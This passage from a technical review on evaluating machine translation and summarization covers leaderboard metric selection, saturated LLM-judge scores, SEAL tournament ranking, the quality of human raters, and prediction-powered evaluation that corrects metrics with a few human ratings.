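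A Billboard chooses its metric by segment-level agreement, so it could easily pick one that is worse at ranking generators. If an organizer had applied such a rule to the 2025 figures in Zhang's study, COMET would have narrowly beaten Gemini, by 0.562 to 0.559. The board would then have ranked translators using a metric with an SPA of 0.633, although another metric reached 0.851. The Billboard's actual rule uses Pearson's correlation over all rated outputs, which might have given a different winner. Kasai and colleagues had too few rated generators to choose a metric by system-level agreement, but WMT now rates enough.

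An organizer can store a downloadable judge and rerun it years later, but can't rerun a company's hosted model after the company withdraws it. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) tested downloadable language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and found that they agreed with people better than traditional neural metrics did at the system level.

### The WMT evaluation competition of 2026

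The 2026 competition came close to testing whether updated and combined metrics hold up on new generators. According to WMT (2026), it covered 21 language pairs, 11 of them new, and developers had to submit their evaluators' scores by August 2. The human ratings came from contrastive ESA, the new side-by-side protocol. Developers therefore had to use older ratings to build evaluators for new systems, often for new languages, and for a rating method they had never seen at scale.

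In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) evaluate translations with a short prompt for GPT-5.4, which they chose by its results on ratings from WMT 2023 and 2025. One of the competition's tasks was to say whether a translation is free of errors, so they had to decide how high a score should count as error-free. The best cutoff for the old ratings might be wrong for the new ones.

They therefore preferred versions of the evaluator whose accuracy changed little when they moved the cutoff, even if another version had a slightly higher peak. Suppose version A peaks at 0.48 and stays above 0.45 over a wide range of cutoffs, while version B reaches 0.52 at one cutoff but drops to 0.35 a few points away. B would score higher on last year's data, but A is the safer choice for next year. An organizer could choose a leaderboard's metric the same way, preferring one that does reasonably well in several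 past years to one that comes first in the latest year.

For translation from English into Northern Sámi, Garland and Berger had no rated translations and didn't know the language, so they took 2,000 passages and damaged half by adding or deleting words, inserting source text or changing the punctuation. They admit that this is no substitute for real data. A judge that can spot random damage may still miss the errors a fluent translator makes.

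*Hy-MT3* cites the competition's findings under the subtitle *Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators*, which agrees with the work of Guttmann and colleagues.

### When LLM judges give every summary top marks

A new judge can also become less useful by giving almost every output a top score. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Preserving What Matters*. They were choosing a model to write summaries at ServiceNow, a software company, and used GPT-4.1 as a judge to score summaries for faithfulness, completeness, understandability and absence of hallucination (made-up content).

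On three public collections, five models' average scores out of 10 were very close:

| Collection | Documents | Overall score | Absence of hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 6,440 | 9.01 to 9.42 | 9.99 to 10.00 |
| Government reports | 973 | 9.00 to 9.34 | 9.97 to 10.00 |
| Patents | 8,565 | 9.23 to 9.55 | 10.00 to 10.00 |

Eight models also summarized 445 of the company's contracts. Their hallucination scores differed by at most 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test with three models and ten languages, every average hallucination score was between 9.95 and 10.

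A large test can measure small differences precisely, so a narrow range of scores doesn't always make a ranking unreliable. If the scores of single summaries have a standard deviation of 0.5, a model's average over 6,440 papers has a standard error of 0.006, and a gap of 0.41 is far too large to be chance. The hallucination scores are a better example of saturation. The study compares models at one point in time, so it doesn't show that the judge once separated generators and later stopped doing so.

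Fahimi and colleagues propose a remedy called the Semantic Scaffold. A language model first reads the document and lists its facts, the questions it answers, and the properties of the people and things in it. It labels each item a main point or a supporting detail. It then checks which items each summary contains. The *fact preservation score* is

$$\frac{\text{main facts kept}}{\text{all main facts}} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{supporting facts kept}}{\text{all supporting facts}}\right)$$

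In one example, a page of camera settings has four main facts and three supporting ones. The score multiplies the share of main facts a summary keeps by the share of supporting facts it leaves out. A small model's summary kept two main facts and one supporting fact, which gives 2/4 × 2/3 = 0.33. GPT-4o's summary kept three main facts and two supporting ones, which gives 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.25. GPT-4o's summary scored lower despite including more of the main facts, because the formula penalizes every supporting fact. A similar score based on questions rewards answers to the main questions and penalizes answers to the others.

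These scores are much more spread out than the judge's. On the contracts, the fact scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.50 and the question scores from 0.27 to 0.75. Fahimi and colleagues take this as a sign that the scaffold can separate models where the judge can't. Their own figures for the contracts make the case look weaker:

| Model | Judge: no hallucination | Judge: completeness | Scaffold: facts | Scaffold: questions |
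|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The judge's completeness scores rank the models in the same order as both scaffold scores, apart from a tie between two Gemini models. Most of the extra spread comes from GPT-4o, which the judge had already ranked last. On this data, the company could have just used the completeness score.

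On short texts from screenshots, the two methods give conflicting results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest completeness score of the eight models but the lowest question score, and human-written summaries had an even lower one. Finding out which method is right would require asking readers which summaries they prefer, which Fahimi and colleagues leave to future work.

They also found a case where the judge's scores spread out for the wrong reason. When models had to summarize several related documents in 100 words, the average hallucination scores fell from about 10 to between 3.6 and 7.0. The team read 30 of the low-scoring summaries and found that the judge was mostly penalizing omitted details as if they were invented ones. Choosing judges by how widely their scores spread would have favored this result despite the error. The model with the highest overall score in this test also broke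 the word limit most often.

### SEAL and rankings from saturated tests

In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to re-rank models on existing tests by comparing answers that the usual scoring treats as nearly equal. They compared the answers of eight models on each of four tests where the leading models had almost the same scores. The tests covered programming, school mathematics, general knowledge and the use of software tools.

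SEAL runs a knockout tournament for each question. A judge, GPT-5.5, first sorts the eight answers roughly by quality, so that the likely best ones don't meet in the first round. It then compares two answers at a time, using fixed principles, such as correctness, and a checklist of details. After a close match, the judge writes a new checklist item about what decided it. One programming task required a function that checks whether three numbers are integers. The first checklist covered only whether the code handled details that the tests missed. The judge later added items on whether the code rejected 3.0, which is a whole number but not stored as an integer.

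A tournament of eight needs seven matches. Including the initial sorting and checklist updates, SEAL makes about 12 model calls per question, compared with 28 for judging every pair. On the programming test, this lowered the estimated cost from $174 to $59.

Chen and colleagues measured success by how closely SEAL's ranking matched the ranking from judging every pair. The rank correlations were 0.95 for programming, 0.83 for mathematics, 1.00 for general knowledge and 0.98 for tool use, and SEAL found the same winner each time. A simpler method, which asks the judge to score each answer separately, reached 0.95, 0.81, 0.86 and 0.93, in the same order, with eight calls. SEAL's advantage is clear only for general knowledge. With only eight models, swapping two neighbors in the ranking accounts for the difference between 0.83 and 0.81 in mathematics.

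The bigger problem is that the same judge produced both rankings. If GPT-5.5 favors long answers or those of a related model, both the full pairwise ranking and SEAL's will carry that bias. No people took part in the comparison. On the mathematics test, the full pairwise ranking had a correlation of −0.57 with the share of correct final answers, so models with more correct answers tended to rank lower. The original scores were close enough for chance to explain some of this. But the judge's decisions also depend on clarity and completeness, so the ranking may no longer measure mathematical ability.

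## Are human judgments a sound standard to update against?

Billboards and learned metrics like COMET both depend on human ratings. If raters consistently make the same mistake, a changing leaderboard will favor metrics that repeat it and may replace a good metric with a worse one.

### Professional translators and WMT's raters

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professionals rate translations that WMT had already rated in 2020. There were ten sets of translations each for English–German and Chinese–English, including two or three sets by human translators. Six professionals per language pair marked errors under the MQM protocol, with three rating each sentence. WMT had instead collected scores from 0 to 100, from researchers and translators for English–German and from crowdworkers for Chinese–English. The crowdworkers compared each output with a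 human reference, not with the Chinese original.

The two sets of ratings put 29 of the 45 English–German pairs in the same order. For Chinese–English they agreed on 18 of 36, no better than tossing coins. Some entries moved a long way:

| Language pair | Entry | Place by WMT's ratings | Place by the professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Human translation, paraphrased | 10 | 3 |
| English–German | Online-B | 5 | 9 |
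| Chinese–English | Second human translation | 9 | 2 |
| Chinese–English | DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 |

(WMT had no rating for one of the Chinese–English human translations, so its ranking there has nine places instead of ten.)

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. WMT's raters put the paraphrased German translation last. Freitag and colleagues attribute this to a preference for literal translations that are easy to check.

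The professionals differed from WMT's raters in both skill and method, so either could explain the new ranking. To separate the two, Freitag and colleagues asked other professionals to simply score each sentence from 0 to 6, and these professionals ranked the systems almost the same way as the MQM ratings had. Crowdworkers using the same scale ranked them differently, and for Chinese–English they put first a system that the MQM ratings placed seventh. The choice of raters therefore seems to matter more than the rating method.

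In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), raters who met stricter requirements marked 3.34 errors per segment, while WMT's raters marked 0.65 under the same error span annotation protocol. The first group took a median of 2.46 minutes per segment, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's raters. Some of the extra errors may be matters of taste, but a fivefold difference suggests that WMT's raters missed many errors.

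Changing the raters also changed which metrics looked good. The table gives the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between metrics and each set of ratings.

| Comparison | WMT's ratings | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, all metrics | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| The same, with human translations added | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Chinese–English, all metrics | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Chinese–English, BLEU and similar metrics only | 0.51 | 0.34 |

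For Chinese–English, BLEU and similar metrics did better than the average metric when judged against WMT's crowdworker ratings, but worse than average when judged against the professionals' ratings. A leaderboard based on the crowdworkers' ratings could have kept an old metric for the wrong reason, though with only eight machine systems, these correlations could be due to chance. For English–German, the metrics did badly at ranking human translations, but this barely showed in WMT's ratings.

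Professional raters also differ in strictness. The strictest English–German rater gave an average of 2.45 error points per segment and the most lenient gave 1.69, although they had similar mixes of work. That gap is larger than the one between the second-best and second-worst machine systems, which scored 2.25 and 2.48. Freitag and colleagues had each rater score all ten translations of a document, so a strict rater penalized every system alike. A leaderboard that compares a new generator's ratings with last year's loses this protection unless the same people rate some of the old outputs again.

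### The disputed cases in Kasai's data

Kasai and colleagues cite these results as a reason to start their Billboards from expert ratings. They also ran a small check on Chinese–English translations and news summaries that experts had scored high and crowdworkers low, or the reverse. They drew 20 translations and 25 summaries from each kind of disagreement and shuffled them. A bilingual speaker then judged each translation good or bad, and Kasai, the paper's first author, did the same for the summaries.

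Both readers mostly sided with the experts. Kasai rated as good 22 of the summaries the experts had preferred and none of those the crowdworkers had preferred. In the published examples, crowdworkers marked down a valid translation that was structured differently from the reference and gave high scores to fluent text with factual errors.

This is modest evidence because Kasai had a stake in the answer, each text had a single reader, and the sample contains only extreme disagreements. The check also can't detect mistakes that experts and crowdworkers both make.

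### Rating methods can go out of date

A method of collecting human ratings, like a metric, can work on weak generators and fail on strong ones. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowdworkers to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of five texts. The texts were stories, local news articles and recipes. Readers who saw GPT-2 output mixed with human writing were right 57.9% of the time. With GPT-3, the figure fell to 49.9%, against 50% for guessing.

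Readers were about as confident with GPT-3 as with GPT-2, so their confidence didn't indicate how reliable their judgments were. They also hardly agreed with each other. Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was between 0.00 and 0.05 for GPT-3. When Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of the readers' explanations, 47% of the labels concerned form, such as spelling and style, and only 25% concerned content. In one story written by GPT-3, some readers took a pirate's wish to be at home with his wife and son as proof of a human author.

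Short training with three practice texts and explanations raised evaluators' accuracy slightly, to 55%, and doubled the share of their comments that were about content. The gain in accuracy wasn't significant for any one kind of text.

Guessing who wrote a text is a different task from judging its quality. A reader who can't tell GPT-3's writing from a person's might still notice that a summary leaves out the main point. The raters' explanations are more worrying for leaderboards, because raters who mostly check spelling and style will have little basis for comparing generators once they all write fluently.

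Translation researchers have had the same worry. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting the use of crowdworkers as evaluators tested older systems, so their findings may not carry over to better ones. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) re-examined a claim that machines had matched human translators on Chinese–English news. Professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human from machine translations. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes human evaluation as in an "arms race" with translation quality, and tries to improve expert ratings by having raters collaborate with each other and with machines.

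### Metrics look better where raters disagree

Researchers often accept an automatic judge if it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. This test is easier to pass when people disagree a lot. Suppose two people label each output good or bad, and a coin toss serves as the judge. The coin toss matches either person's label half the time. It therefore fails the test if the two people agree on 80% of outputs, but passes if they agree on only 20%.

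In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) found this effect with a real judge, Claude 3 Sonnet. The model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on a dataset in which five people had answered the same questions. The table gives Krippendorff's α.

| Sentence pairs | People with each other | Claude with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
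| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| At most three agree (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over the whole collection, Claude seems to match people's judgments as well as they match each other's. But where the right answer is clear to everyone, Claude matches people much less well than they match each other. Its agreement with people is lowest on the disputed pairs, and it compares best there only because agreement among people drops even more. The comparison also slightly favors Claude, because it only has to match the majority, while each person has to match every other person. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for clear and disputed cases.

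Disputed cases become more common as generators get closer in quality, because raters have smaller differences to go on. This also makes it harder to choose between metrics, even for a Billboard, which compares metrics only with each other. Zouhar's team found that two raters' scores for the same passage differed by about 20 points on average. If all of that is random and follows a bell curve, each score has noise with a standard deviation of about 18 points. Take two metrics whose correlations with true quality are 0.8 and 0.6:

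| Spread of true quality | Better metric's correlation with ratings | Worse metric's correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 5 points | 0.21 | 0.16 |

With 500 ratings, each correlation in the bottom row is uncertain by about 0.04, so the worse metric could easily rank first. In practice the metrics' accuracy would fall too, as the earlier example of noise and spread showed.

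Expert ratings have this problem too. Elangovan and colleagues also analyzed the collection that supplied the expert ratings for the summarization Billboard. All three experts gave the same relevance score to only 14% of the summaries. On the 19% with the least agreement, Mistral Large was the best of three judges when compared with the experts' median score, but Claude 3 Sonnet was the best when compared with a single expert's score.

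Some of this disagreement arises because two careful readers can want different things from a summary, not because either made an error. Averaging their scores then produces a standard that neither holds.

### What the raters value

A translation can be *adequate* (convey the original's meaning) without being *fluent* (natural to read). *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) splits the MQM errors from WMT 2023 and 2024 into adequacy errors and fluency errors. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, depending on the dataset, one system was more adequate and the other more fluent, so a metric's ranking of the pair has to favor one quality over the other.

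The total MQM score mostly reflects adequacy. On average, it put 96% of the pairs in the same order as adequacy errors alone, and 76% in the same order as fluency errors alone. One reason is that adequacy errors tend to be more severe. Another is the choice of systems. For example, two systems might have 1 and 3 points of adequacy errors, but 1.2 and 1.0 points of fluency errors. Adequacy then determines which has the better total, and a metric that ignores fluency will look excellent. The same metric would look poor among systems that differ mainly in fluency, even with the same raters and instructions.

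To even out the differences in adequacy and fluency, Shayegh and colleagues built artificial systems from the real translations. The first system got the most adequate translation of every passage, the second got the next most adequate, and so on. They did the same for fluency. This changed the ranking of the metrics. The table compares the largest CometKiwi model, which leans towards adequacy, with a MetricX model they trained themselves, by pairwise accuracy among 13 metrics.

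| Metric | Real WMT systems | Balanced artificial systems |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi XXL | 0.889 (1st) | 0.805 (7th) |
| MetricX, retrained | 0.862 (7th) | 0.833 (3rd) |

A Billboard using pairwise accuracy would have picked CometKiwi XXL from the real systems but not from the artificial ones. The winner on the balanced set was a metric trained only on adequacy errors, so "balanced" doesn't mean that both qualities count equally.

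Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, criticize the artificial systems as unrealistic, partly because each one's scores vary too little from passage to passage. They keep the real systems and give some of them more weight. Their balance parameter is

$$\beta = \frac{\text{variance of adequacy}}{\text{variance of adequacy} + \text{variance of fluency}}$$

where the variances are across systems. By the variances published in 2025, β is about 0.9 for Chinese–English in 2023 and 0.7 for English–German in 2024. For a chosen β, a program finds the weights that achieve it while staying as close to equal as possible.

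When Shayegh and Kazemi varied β, several versions of MetricX and xCOMET repeatedly swapped ranks on the Chinese–English data, while the order stayed nearly the same on the English–German data. They picked these two datasets to show both outcomes, so we can't infer from them how common either is. They also found that removing systems at random can reorder the metrics, and that the balance between adequacy and fluency is not the main cause of this reordering.

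No value of β is neutral, since nobody knows what mix of systems a metric will face in future. Shayegh and Kazemi suggest writing a few pairs of translations in which one is slightly more adequate and the other slightly more fluent, deciding which is better for the intended purpose, and choosing β to match. A legal translator and a novelist would probably choose different values.

### How many ratings a new generator needs

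Freitag and colleagues estimated how many MQM ratings per system would give nearly the same ranking as their full data, with an expected Kendall's τ of 0.9, or about two reversed pairs out of 45 for ten systems. They estimated 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English, where the machine systems were harder to separate.

At 34 seconds per segment, the durations WMT's raters averaged in the 2026 comparison, 951 ratings would take about 9 hours. At 6.31 minutes per segment, the pace of the slowest and most thorough raters in that study, they would take 100 hours. For Chinese–English, the same calculation gives 35 and 391 hours. These figures are rough because the protocols differ and careful raters may need fewer segments. More ratings would also reduce only the error from rating too few sentences, and wouldn't remove a bias that the raters share.

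The choice of sentences affects how many human ratings are needed to compare systems reliably. With 900 ratings per system, Freitag and colleagues got a more accurate ranking from three consecutive sentences in each of many documents than from longer stretches of fewer documents. Rating the same sentences for every system also helps. On six WMT datasets, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* found that using different passages for two systems raised the variance of their estimated difference by 16% to 181% on average.

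### Correcting a metric with a few ratings

The same paper, from August 2026, proposes *prediction-powered evaluation*, in which people rate a small sample of passages and the metric scores all of them. The method measures the metric's error on the rated passages and subtracts it from the metric's result on the rest.

Suppose that systems A and B have each translated 1,000 passages, and people rate both translations of 100. These are A's average leads over B:

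| | 100 rated passages | 900 unrated passages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 | Unknown |
| Metric | 3.5 | 4.0 |

On the rated passages, the metric exaggerates A's lead by 2.5 points. Subtracting this from the metric's result on the unrated passages gives 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. That is higher than the raters' figure of 1.0 because A's lead on the metric is half a point larger on the unrated passages than on the rated ones, so the rated sample was apparently slightly unfavorable to A.

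A poor metric adds noise, so the full method uses a factor λ to control how much it counts:

$$\text{estimated lead} = \lambda \cdot 4.0 + (1.0 - \lambda \cdot 3.5)$$

The estimate is 1.5 with λ = 1, 1.25 with λ = 0.5, and the raters' figure alone with λ = 0. The best λ depends on how closely the metric's leads match the raters' leads from passage to passage, which can be measured on the rated passages. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many random samples. If the metric overrates A's style by the same amount everywhere, the error appears in both terms and cancels.

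In tests on the WMT data, 95% confidence intervals from the LLM judge GEMBA alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone. The ordinary significance test produced too many false positives when there were few ratings, and a permutation test was more reliable.

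If many passages are unrated, a metric saves about r² of the human ratings, where r is the correlation, across passages, between one system's lead over another in human ratings and its lead in the metric's scores. A correlation of 0.63 saves 40%. The paper averages r² over all pairs of systems and ranks metrics by the result, the *Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio*. This ratio separates metrics more clearly than the usual system-level measures. On Japanese–English data from 2023, 500 of 595 pairs of metrics differed significantly on this ratio, compared with 338 on soft pairwise accuracy.

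A high saving ratio doesn't make a metric safe to use alone. Squaring the correlation removes its sign, so a metric with a correlation of −0.63 saves as much as one with 0.63, even though the negatively correlated metric would tend to score the worse translation higher.

The savings can also be small. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used a similar correction for summarization and question answering and cut costs by only 7% to 13%. They proved that no other unbiased method could do better with the same metric and ratings. Larger savings would require a better metric or a clearer task for the raters.

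A good metric can reduce the number of human ratings needed to compare two generators, but not how quickly that number grows as the generators converge. Suppose A's lead over B varies between passages with a standard deviation of 25 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 5 points requires ratings on about 196 passages, while a lead of 1 point requires about 4,900. A metric that saves 40% of the ratings reduces these to 118 and about 2,900, but the smaller lead still requires 25 times as many.

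The method also needs ratings for every generator it compares. WMT could use it now that people rate nearly all the systems there, but a Billboard can't use it for an entry that nobody has rated, because the metric's error on that entry can't be measured. The corrected scores are "unbiased" only as estimates of what the same raters would say about the remaining passages. If crowdworkers underrate free translations, the corrected scores for those translations will also be too low.
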